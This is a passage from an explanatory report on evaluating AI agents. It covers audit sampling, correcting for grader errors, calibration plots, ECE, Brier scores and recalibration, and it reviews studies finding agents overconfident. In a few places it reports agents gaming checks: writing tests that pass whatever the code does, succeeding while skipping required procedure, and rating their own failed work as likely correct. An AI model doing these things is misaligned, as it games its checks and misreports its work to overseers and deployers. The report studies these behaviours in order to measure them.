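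A small random audit solves the problem. The team draws 20 of the 200 unreviewed claims at random and finds 17 of them right. Each claim had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so each audited claim counts for ten:

(200 + 17 × 10) / 500 = 370/500 = 74%

The estimate is noisy, since one more error among the 20 would lower it by two points. It also depends on the files being drawn at random. If staff pick files that look odd, the weighting counts each of those files as ten, which skews the estimate.

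Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend a version of this audit that starts from a prediction. If software predicts that 95% of the 200 unreviewed claims are right, the starting estimate is 190. At that rate, 19 of the 20 audited claims should be right, but the team found 17. Scaled up to 200 claims, the shortfall of two becomes 20, which lowers the estimate to 170. The method is unbiased even when the predictions are poor, and it is less noisy when they track the outcome of each claim. Ameur and colleagues also suggest auditing more of the claims whose outcome is hard to predict, as long as every claim has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

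### Correcting for a grader's errors

Now suppose an AI model grades all 500 claims. It passes 95% of the right claims (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of the wrong ones (its specificity), passing the other 30%. On average it passes 351.5 of the 370 right claims and 39 of the 130 wrong ones, so the display shows 78.1%.

If the retailer knows both rates, it can work backwards:

true accuracy = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

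= (0.781 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.481 / 0.65 = 74%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and point out that an imperfect grader overstates low accuracies and understates high ones. For the refund grader, the two kinds of error cancel out when true accuracy is about 86%. The grader also makes changes look smaller, so a real fall from 74% to 62% would appear as a fall from 78% to 70%.

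In practice the retailer has to estimate the grader's error rates from human labels. Suppose staff label a random 100 of the 500 claims and find 74 right. The grader passes 70 of those 74 and 8 of the 26 wrong ones. It also passes 312 (78%) of the remaining 400 claims, which no person has checked. With the error rates from the sample, the formula again gives an estimated accuracy of 74%.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same sample more directly. The grader passed 78 of the 100 claims and the staff passed 74, so the grader's pass rate was four points too high. Subtracting four points from its 78% pass rate on the other claims also gives 74%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A tuned version, PPI++, gives a weak grader less influence.

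Their formulas imply the following for the refund figures:

| Method, with 100 human labels | Typical chance error (one standard error) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.0 points |
| PPI++ | 3.5 points |

With this grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the grader. Even with PPI++, the grader adds only about as much information as 60 more human labels.

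*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe the extreme case, in an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, while human reviewers found 23 defects. A gate that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the correction formula divides zero by zero. The AI grader had detected many of the problems, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate.

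Researchers disagree about which method stays accurate when conditions change. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the share of right answers differs between the labelled sample and the new tasks, a difference that can bias prediction-powered inference. But the correction assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same, and Ameur and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. They cite an analysis in which three graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest web-agent runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In their own simulation of four agents, a single correction for all of them was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points.

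The retailer should draw a fresh random sample from its own current claims, because error rates that the vendor measured at another shop may not apply, and the retailer's own rates from before Christmas may not either.

### What counts as a task, and as a success

Even with perfect labels, someone has to decide which tasks to count. Suppose that in 40 of the 130 failures, the agent stopped halfway and passed the claim to a person. If the display leaves these out, accuracy rises from 74% (370/500) to 80% (370/460). For one set of tasks, Advani similarly left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without reporting success or failure, which was reasonable because the study was about false reports. But the refunds manager has to find someone to finish the 40 claims. A display could avoid the problem by showing all three counts: 370 right, 90 wrong and 40 abandoned.

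The accuracy figure also depends on how partial success is counted. If 50 of the wrong refunds had the right decision but the wrong amount, giving each half credit would raise the figure to 79%. METR's maintainers rated how close each code change was to being ready to merge. They rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way there, though they would have merged only 68%. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) divides computer tasks into subgoals and records progress on each. This helps a developer find where an agent goes wrong, but half credit is misleading if the customer has to write in again.

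A result can also pass every test and still not meet the user's need. METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing code changes written by agents from 2024 and 2025, even after adjusting for how strictly maintainers judge human work. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments. *TensorBench* (2026) found that some agents added tests that passed regardless of what the code did.

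In customer service, following procedure is part of the job. An agent that pays the right refund without verifying the customer's identity got the right result by luck. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) rescored retail runs and stopped counting successes that involved a serious breach of procedure. GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%, which moved it from second place to last among the three models tested. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the display also states what counts as success.

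### Who publishes the figure

A figure computed from the agent's own reports leaves out failures that the agent did not notice or disclose. The developer can run thousands of controlled tests, but it wants to sell the agent and chooses which tests to publish. It has reason to leave out abandoned runs, not to report tests that accept incorrect work, and to look for tests that reject correct work, since these lower the agent's score. OpenAI reported both kinds of faulty test in SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

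The deployer sees the live work, the complaints and the repairs. But a manager who chose the agent may not want to pay for a review that makes the choice look bad, and staff may fix errors without recording them. Some deployers do publish bad news. Zhang, Wang and Lei did, and they work for Lumivate, the company behind the ordering agent.

An outside auditor has less to gain from a high score, but usually sees only test runs and may have interests of its own. Datacurve, which found many errors in SWE-Bench Pro, makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE. It reported that DeepSWE's tests accept wrong solutions 0.3% of the time. Zhang, Bai and colleagues removed pieces from DeepSWE's reference solutions one at a time, and on 36 of 106 tasks the tests passed at least one incomplete version. They still rate DeepSWE's tests as the strongest they examined. Datacurve's figure comes from real attempts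 by agents, which may rarely contain gaps of that kind.

The retailer is best placed to compute the refund agent's accuracy, because it has the payment records, the complaints and the case files. Someone outside the refunds team should draw the audit sample and label it without seeing the agent's confidence.

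## How is a calibration plot built and read?

A calibration plot needs, for each finished task, the confidence the agent gave before anyone knew the outcome and the outcome label. The refunds manager has both for all 500 claims, and we assume the labels are correct unless we say otherwise.

### Building the plot

1. Sort the claims into groups by confidence. The refund agent only ever gives five values, so each value forms a group. An agent that gives values like 83% or 91.5% needs ranges, such as 80% to 90%.
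2. Divide the number of right claims in each group by the size of the group. This is the group's success rate.
3. Draw a square chart with confidence along the bottom and success rate up the side, and mark one point for each group.
4. Draw a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A point on this line has a success rate equal to its confidence.
5. Add the number of claims in each group, and an error bar through each point.

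These are the refund agent's figures:

| Confidence | Right | Success rate | Confidence minus success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30 of 50 | 60% | −5 points | 46% to 72% |
| 65% | 30 of 50 | 60% | +5 points | 46% to 72% |
| 75% | 65 of 100 | 65% | +10 points | 55% to 74% |
| 85% | 75 of 100 | 75% | +10 points | 66% to 82% |
| 95% | 170 of 200 | 85% | +10 points | 79% to 89% |

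The point for 55% lies slightly above the diagonal and the other four lie below it.

If a group covers a range of confidence levels, its point belongs at the group's average confidence. Some plots use the middle of the range instead, which can show a gap between confidence and accuracy where there is none. For example, if the claims between 90% and 100% have an average confidence of 92%, plotting them at 95% makes a well-calibrated agent look three points overconfident.

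The group counts usually appear as a small bar chart under the plot. Weather forecasters call this a sharpness diagram, and the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* page describes using it with the calibration plot to check seasonal forecasts. For the refund agent, the bars show that it gave 95% confidence on 40% of all claims, so that point matters most to the manager. The agent never gave a confidence below 55%, so the plot doesn't show how accurate it would be in that range.

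### Four shapes

With the same five confidence levels, the success rates of some other agents might look like this:

| | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Underconfident | 70% | 78% | 86% | 93% | 98% |
| Flat | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Reversed | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 65% |

An overconfident agent's points lie below the diagonal because it succeeds less often than its confidence implies. Matsnev plotted calibration for agents built on GPT-5.1, using three ways of obtaining confidence on five benchmarks, and every curve was below the diagonal.

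Underconfidence puts the points above the diagonal. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, found this in a version of Laya, a small open model that reads a case and gives a probability for each of several set answers. Laya isn't an agent, but the plot works the same way for any system that states probabilities. This version's average confidence was 55% and its accuracy was 77%, and every point was above the diagonal. Readers of the model's documentation would have expected overconfidence. Someone relying on such a model's confidence would check many results that were right.

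A flat line means success doesn't depend on confidence. The agent in the third row is underconfident on the left and overconfident on the right, but its main fault is that a claim made with 95% confidence is no more likely to be correct than one made with 55%.

On a reversed line, the success rate falls as confidence rises, so the manager should worry most about the claims the agent is surest of. A dip between two neighbouring points is usually due to chance. If the whole line slopes down in a plot of hundreds of claims, she should first rule out a recording error, such as software that stores the probability of failure instead of success.

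### Which gaps are real?

For the group where the refund agent states 95% confidence, the Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from about 79% to 89%. The whole interval is below 95%, which shows that the agent is overconfident in this group. For the 55% group, the interval runs from about 46% to 72%. This includes 55%, so the agent may not be underconfident there. The 65% group has the same results and therefore the same interval, which also includes 65%.

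The intervals for 75% and 85% also lie below the stated confidence, though the 75% interval is only just below. With five groups, even a perfectly calibrated agent has roughly a one in four chance that at least one interval will miss the stated confidence, so the 75% result would be weak evidence on its own.

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced another kind of error bar, drawn around the diagonal. These consistency bars show where each point would probably fall if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. For the 95% group, a computer simulates 200 claims that each have a 95% chance of being right, counts how many are right, and repeats this many times. The bar covers the middle 95% of the simulated success rates, from 92% to 98%, and the agent's 85% is far below it. For the 55% group, the bar runs from 42% to 68%, which includes the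 agent's 60%.

Like the intervals for running accuracy, both kinds of bar are too narrow when claims are related. In Nandakishore's data, which had five questions per case, accounting for that relation made an interval for accuracy about 1.2 times as wide.

Neither kind of bar accounts for wrong labels. If the agent were perfectly calibrated at 95%, with 190 of 200 claims correct, but a strict reviewer wrongly failed one in ten of the correct claims, the plot would show 171 of 200, or 85.5%, almost exactly where the refund agent's point is. The same problem affected τ-bench, where earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, the agents' calibration improved noticeably, because the faulty answer keys had made confident, correct agents look overconfident.

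### ECE and the signed gap

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), take the size of each group's gap, ignoring its direction, and weight it by the number of claims:

ECE = (50 × 5 + 50 × 5 + 100 × 10 + 100 × 10 + 200 × 10) / 500 = 9 points, or 0.09

The signed gap keeps the direction. It is the agent's mean confidence minus its accuracy, 82% − 74% = 8 points, and the group gaps add up to the same figure:

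(−50 × 5 + 50 × 5 + 100 × 10 + 100 × 10 + 200 × 10) / 500 = 8 points

The ECE and the signed gap differ because the 55% group is underconfident, which adds half a point to the ECE but takes half a point off the signed gap. If every group's gap had the same direction, the two would be equal in size however the claims were grouped. This happened with Nandakishore's underconfident model, whose ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width ranges and with equal-size groups.

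A display should show both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the signed gap. With only an ECE of 0.09, the manager can't tell whether to trust the agent's figures less or more. A signed gap of zero doesn't prove that the agent is calibrated, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

ECE also depends on sample size. It can't be negative, so chance differences between confidence and success tend to raise it. A perfectly calibrated agent with the refund agent's mix of confidence levels would average an ECE of about 0.03 over 500 claims and about 0.09 over 50 claims, the same as the refund agent's actual score. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that this bias is worst for well-calibrated models and small samples, so a well-calibrated new agent with only 50 claims may get an unfairly poor ECE.

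*TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that choose from a fixed set of options, therefore divides each ECE by the ECE expected from chance alone. A perfectly calibrated model averages a ratio of 1 but can reach about 1.5 by chance. The refund agent's ratio is about 3, which supports the conclusion from the error bars.

### Calibrated but uninformative

The perfectly calibrated agent that gives every claim 74% confidence has a single point on its plot, on the diagonal. If the manager has time to check 200 of its claims, she can only pick them at random, and will find about 52 of the 130 errors. With the refund agent, she can check the 200 claims that got 75% or less and find 75 errors, so the worse-calibrated agent is more useful to her.

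*CALIBER* (2026), a method for training language models to state their confidence, reports two other scores next to ECE for this reason. One is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures discrimination. To compute it, pair every right claim with every wrong one and find the share of pairs in which the right claim has the higher confidence. Ties count as half. The refund agent has 370 × 130 = 48,100 pairs. The right claim has the higher confidence in 25,825 of them, and 10,450 are ties:

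AUROC = (25,825 + 10,450 / 2) / 48,100 = 0.65

The agent that always says 74% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. (If ties counted as zero, the refund agent would score only 0.54, so the treatment of ties matters a lot for an agent that uses few confidence levels.)

The other is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. A correct claim made with 95% confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The refund agent's average is 0.1905.

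The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split this score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

0.1905 = 0.1924 − 0.0104 + 0.0085

Uncertainty depends only on the agent's accuracy. At 74% accuracy, it is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924, which is also the Brier score of the agent whose confidence is always 74%. Uncertainty is highest at 50% accuracy and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. At 95% accuracy, it is only 0.0475. Comparing the Brier scores of agents that do work of different difficulty is therefore misleading.

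Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the overall 74%. It is the squared difference between each group's success rate and 74%, averaged over all claims. The 95% group, where 85% of claims were right, contributes most. If every group had the same success rate, the plot would be a flat line and resolution would be zero. Resolution is subtracted because a wider spread makes confidence more informative.

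Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate. It uses the same gaps as the ECE, but squaring gives large gaps more weight. Four fifths of the claims have gaps of ten points (0.10² = 0.01) and the rest have gaps of five points (0.05² = 0.0025), so the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.0085.

The refund agent's Brier score of 0.1905 is therefore barely better than the 0.1924 an agent would get by always reporting 74% confidence. The useful information in its confidence improves the score by 0.0104, but overconfidence cancels most of that improvement.

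Poor calibration can make forecasts score worse than always forecasting the average frequency. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) splits the scores of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016. The European weather centre's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the average frequency of rain. These forecasts separated wet days from dry ones better than two of the three rival methods did, but they were badly calibrated.

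### How the choice of groups changes the picture

Suppose the manager merges the 55% and 65% groups. The merged group has an average confidence of 60% and a success rate of 60%, so its point is on the diagonal. The merge removes two small gaps from the plot and lowers the ECE from 0.09 to 0.08, although no claim has changed.

Merging groups never raises the ECE, because gaps in the same direction add up and gaps in opposite directions cancel. A plot with too few groups can therefore make an agent look better calibrated than it is. Splitting groups can reveal the gaps that cancelled, but it leaves fewer claims in each group, so chance accounts for more of each gap. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calculates that the best number of groups grows with the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the number of groups takes eight times as many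 claims.

The plot also depends on where the groups begin and end. Ranges of equal width are easy to read, but some may contain almost no forecasts. Groups with equal numbers of forecasts have similar error bars, but one group may stretch from 40% to 80%. When there are few data, small changes to the groups can greatly change the plot. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one of the Niamey forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 ranges of equal width. The three plots looked very different, and one had a sharp spike at about 25%.

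Their alternative, the CORP diagram, lets the data determine the groups. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the line that fits the outcomes best among all lines that never fall as confidence rises. The procedure that finds it, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the refund agent had got 36 of the 50 claims at 55% right instead of 30:

1. Put the confidence levels in order and compute the success rate at each: 72%, 60%, 65%, 75% and 85%.
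2. Look for a level with a higher success rate than the next one. Here 72% is higher than 60%, so pool the two groups. Together they have 66 right out of 100, or 66%.
3. Check again. The pooled 66% is higher than the next group's 65%, so pool that group as well. The result is 131 right out of 200, or 65.5%.
4. The remaining rates, 75% and 85%, are in order, so stop.

The finished diagram is flat at a 65.5% success rate from 55% to 75% confidence, then rises. Within the flat range, the data give no evidence that higher confidence goes with more success. If an agent gives a different confidence for every claim, each claim starts as its own group, with a success rate of 0% or 100%, and the same steps merge these groups.

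In the refund agent's real figures, the success rate never falls as confidence rises, so nothing needs pooling. The CORP diagram therefore has the same five points as the ordinary plot, and the Brier score splits into the same three parts.

For the European weather centre's forecasts in Niamey, CORP produced a curve with long flat stretches. It rained on 12.5% of the days with a forecast between 17% and 38%, and on 48% of those with a forecast between 40% and 81%. In simulations where Dimitriadis and colleagues knew the true curve, CORP came closer to it than fixed ranges or equal-sized groups did, at every sample size they tried.

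CORP's weakness is its assumption that the success rate never falls as confidence rises. If an agent's success rate really fell steadily as its confidence rose, the algorithm would pool all its predictions into one group and draw a flat line. Dimitriadis and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that practitioners routinely dismiss falling lines as artefacts. That is reasonable for weather forecasts but less clearly so for a new AI agent, so it's worth looking at an ordinary calibration plot as well.

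### Recalibration

If the agent has been right on 85% of the claims it made with 95% confidence, the display could show 85% the next time the agent reports 95%. Replacing stated confidence with a figure based on past outcomes is called recalibration. Its simplest form, histogram binning, is a lookup table. For the refund agent, 55% and 65% both become 60%, 75% becomes 65%, 85% becomes 75%, and 95% becomes 85%.

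Subtracting the signed gap of eight points from every confidence figure would be even simpler, but it doesn't work as well. Mean confidence would match accuracy, yet claims at 55% would drop to 47%, well below their 60% success rate, and the ECE would still be 0.03.

Temperature scaling changes all the figures with a single number, T, which is chosen to fit past outcomes. For an agent that states one probability c for each task, it works on the log-odds:

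new log-odds = log(c / (1 − c)) / T

A T above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away from 50%. The best fit to the refund record is about T = 1.67. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Dividing that by T gives 1.76, or odds of about 5.8 to 1, which is a confidence of 85%. The other levels become 53%, 59%, 66% and 74%, and the ECE on these claims drops from 0.09 to about 0.01. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the log-odds up or down. Isotonic regression can also recalibrate confidence, using the height of the CORP line as the new value.

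The lookup table brings the ECE on the 500 claims to exactly zero because it was made from those claims, so the manager has to test it on others to find out whether it works. If her record is short, she can use cross-fitting, which means dividing the claims into five parts, fitting the recalibration on four of them, applying it to the fifth, and repeating until a recalibration has been applied to each part.

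Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared the methods this way on 1,065 test questions for the general version of Laya. They fitted a separate recalibration for each of four question types. Histogram binning and isotonic regression both had zero error on the questions used for fitting. On held-out questions, their average ECE across the four types was about 0.075, roughly half the original 0.143. Temperature scaling did about as well (0.078), and Platt scaling did better (0.046).

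Temperature scaling needed 10 labelled questions of each type to remove a good part of the error, while Platt scaling needed 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80.

Isotonic regression has had mixed results elsewhere, and sample size probably explains much of the difference. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used it on a rain forecaster built from about 145,000 days of Australian weather. It cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 and hardly changed accuracy. Nandakishore fitted it on only 1,000 answers from 200 cases. It fitted those answers better than any other method, and it lowered the ECE on new cases. But on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors very heavily, it did worse on new cases than no recalibration. Scaling with a single temperature cut the ECE on the new cases from 0.204 to 0.037.

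*CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, found the same problem more widely. Methods based on groups ranked well on ECE but did worse than smooth curves on the Brier score. For a record of 500 claims, temperature or Platt scaling is probably the safer choice.

Recalibration lets the manager take the agent's confidence figures at face value, but it can't make the agent better at spotting its own errors. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that recalibration can only reduce the calibration part of a score. For the refund agent that part is 0.0085, so even perfect recalibration would only lower its Brier score from 0.1905 to 0.1820. Recalibration may give some claims equal confidence, but as long as it never reverses the order of any two, the 200 claims most in need of checking stay the same.

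The retailer should also redo the recalibration when it restarts the count for a new version of the agent. The display should label its figures as either the agent's own or recalibrated. Otherwise, a manager who has learned to take ten points off the agent's 95% might do the same to a figure that has already been corrected.

### Plots that combine different tasks

After recalibration, the refund agent's 200 most confident claims have a confidence of 85%, and 170 of them are right, so the point is exactly on the diagonal. Suppose 100 of the claims concern late parcels, with 95 right, and 100 concern damaged goods, with 75 right. The agent is then ten points underconfident about parcels and ten points overconfident about damaged goods. The combined plot shows neither error, and recalibrating the combined figures again would change nothing.

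A low combined ECE often hides miscalibration within groups of questions. On Khan and Misri's 1,065 questions, the model had a combined ECE of 0.073, which looks acceptable. But it was overconfident on questions with 12 options, averaging 95% confidence and 72% accuracy, and underconfident by five points on questions with three to five options. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the combined ECE to 0.173, because the two types needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each type halved the average ECE across types.

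Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, reports a similar result for a model that answers questions in 27 European languages. Its ECE was 0.016 on the combined data but averaged 0.035 when each of the 11 data sources was measured separately. The model was overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident when judging grammar. Language made little difference to calibration on matched questions in 26 languages. Imam concludes that a system needs a new calibration check when it moves to a new kind of task, and less so when it moves to a new language.

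Combining results can also hide calibration errors in agents. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined software that predicts partway through a run whether an agent will succeed. One combined calibration gap was below two percentage points, but the gaps for some individual targets were between 10 and 14. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured confidence at several stages of runs of up to 50 steps and found that combining the measurements hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

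Researchers call the stricter standard multicalibration. A system meets it if its confidence is calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks medical questions and needs the confidence figures to be calibrated for medicine in particular. Someone still has to choose the list, and calibration may vary within each group. For example, in Khan and Misri's group of questions with three to five options, the model was underconfident by 22 points in Japanese and overconfident by 15 in Arabic. Some of that difference may be chance, since the test set averaged only 27 questions per language.

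A separate plot for each type of claim would have too few claims at each point. Even with only two types and five confidence levels, each point would average just 50 of the retailer's claims. It would be more practical to show one plot for all claims and list the signed gap for each main type beside it. With 100 claims, a signed gap is typically off by about four points due to chance, which is small enough for readers to spot a type on which the agent is overconfident by ten points or more.

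## Does an agent's stated confidence match its success?

Most of the agents that researchers have tested state more confidence than their results justify. The average gap ranges from about three points, for the best agent on one set of questions, to 77 points for another agent on hard coding tasks. Agents also differ in how well their confidence separates right results from wrong ones, from no better than chance to fairly well. These findings vary with the model, the kind of task and the method used to obtain the confidence figure.

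### Four ways to get a figure

The simplest method is to ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A developer can ask before the work starts (when the refund agent has seen only the claim and the policy), at set points during the work, or at the end, when the agent can review what it did. The developer can also ask a second copy of the same model to review the work and give the rating. If the agent gives a number at every step, software has to reduce those numbers to one figure for the whole task, for example by taking the last, the lowest or the average.

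A second method is to run the agent several times on the same claim and count how often the results agree. If the agent refuses claim 501 in four runs out of five, its confidence in refusing is 80%. This works best when results are easy to compare, as refund amounts are. Code changes are harder to compare because two different ones may both work. The method also can't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they kept failing them.

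Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced a third method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). As a language model writes, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). HTC condenses the probabilities from a whole run into 48 numbers that describe how the probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, what they look like at the start and end, and the run's length. A small statistical model (a logistic regression), fitted to past runs labeled with their outcomes, turns these numbers into a probability of success.

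A probe works in much the same way, but it uses the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) take the representation at the end of each action, average these over the run, compress the average to 64 numbers and fit a logistic regression to them.

| Method | Access needed | Labelled past runs needed | Extra cost per task |
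|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Ordinary | None | One question, or a separate review |
| Repeated runs | Ordinary, plus a safe copy of the payment system | None | A full run for each repetition |
| HTC | Token probabilities | A hundred or more | Very little |
| Probe | Internal representations | A few hundred | Very little |

A retailer that rents a commercial model can usually estimate its confidence only by asking the model or by running it repeatedly. Most providers don't release internal representations, and many don't release token probabilities, although Zhang and colleagues could get them for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Because of these limits, Rabanser and colleagues chose to study the asking method, as did Matsnev.

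Asking an agent to report its uncertainty may slightly lower its success rate. Matsnev compared three prompts, each requiring more of this reporting than the last. Average success across five models fell from 28.6% with the least demanding prompt to 27.0% with the most demanding, a drop that might be due to chance.

### Why a whole task is harder to judge than one answer

On single questions, the better models are fairly well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models on 200 questions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.07, close to a human tester's 0.05. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had an ECE of 0.14.

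Errors accumulate in longer tasks. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, and any error spoils the result. The agent will succeed only 67% of the time, but if it bases its confidence on the last step alone, it will report about 98%. Zhang and colleagues point out that one early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can mislead the agent at every later step and leave it highly confident in a wrong result. Tools add errors of their own, such as a failed connection or a faulty record.

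Long tasks also provide less to learn from. The refund agent can reach the right decision whether it looks up the order or the customer's history first. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that when many paths are valid, only the final outcome makes a sensible label. A run of dozens of steps then yields a single label, which requires completing the run and checking the result.

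A confidence score can also seem to predict an agent's success when it only reflects the length of the run. Agents that get stuck keep trying, so long runs fail more often. Matsnev tested GPT-5.1 on simulated household chores and multiplied the confidence figures it gave at each step. The products separated successes from failures very well, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96. But random numbers multiplied the same way scored between 0.92 and 0.94, because longer runs multiply more numbers below 1 and so have smaller products. Dividing 1 by the number of steps did better still. Anyone who tests a confidence method on agents should therefore check whether it beats a count of the steps.

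### Agents tend to approve finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared asking agents for their confidence at different times. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and gave them to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One copy of each model wrote a code change, and another estimated the chance that the change would pass the tests.

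Before the work began, the estimating copy could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, it saw the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change. A variant of the final review used a prompt to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The table gives each model's mean confidence, with the AUROC in brackets:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
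|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| At 75% of the steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

After the work, Gemini's mean confidence was 77%, but only 22% of its changes passed. Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 in the same review and 0.14 on the single questions in *ConfidenceBench*. Some of that difference is because the coding tasks were harder. Opus 4.5 solved only 27% of them, while it answered 75% of the questions correctly.

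Faulty tests can't explain the overconfidence. Correcting for the error rates that Datacurve found in SWE-Bench Pro's tests would put the true success rates at about 39%, 20% and 27%, still far below the stated confidence.

For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates from an ordinary review afterwards, even though the copy of the model making them had less information. The samples are too small to be sure, however. For GPT, the 95% interval for the AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one task, on a browser's dark mode, the estimate before the work was 45% because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The estimate after a review of the finished code was 82%, but the code failed.

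Confidence usually fell during a run, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. By the last checkpoint, the ECE was 0.19 for GPT and 0.21 for Claude, lower than in any of the final reviews. When most tasks fail, lowering an agent's confidence improves its ECE. With AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.52, the confidence estimates at that checkpoint were still nearly useless for telling which runs would fail.

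The same caution applies to the prompt that asked for bugs. It lowered mean confidence by 12 to 15 points and cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, confidence fell by 11 points on changes that worked and 12 points on changes that didn't, so the agent had simply become less confident overall. Recalibrating GPT's ordinary reviews with Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.01 without the extra cost.

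Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Looking for bugs may have helped these models find real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant. In one case, a one-line fix for a missing field in a library catalogue failed. Confidence in it was 85% after an ordinary review but 25% after the review that looked for bugs, which traced the data further and found that a later function would still leave the field out.

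Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't prevent overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident about their own changes and each other's. Both were more confident in GPT's changes. GPT's mean confidence was 74% for its own changes and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's and 72% for its own. They may have been recognising better work rather than showing favouritism, since GPT succeeded more often overall. Agreement between models offers little reassurance either. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

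### Newer models

Rabanser and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in April and May 2026. They asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 right after it finished a task. The newer models, particularly Anthropic's, were clearly better calibrated than the older ones.

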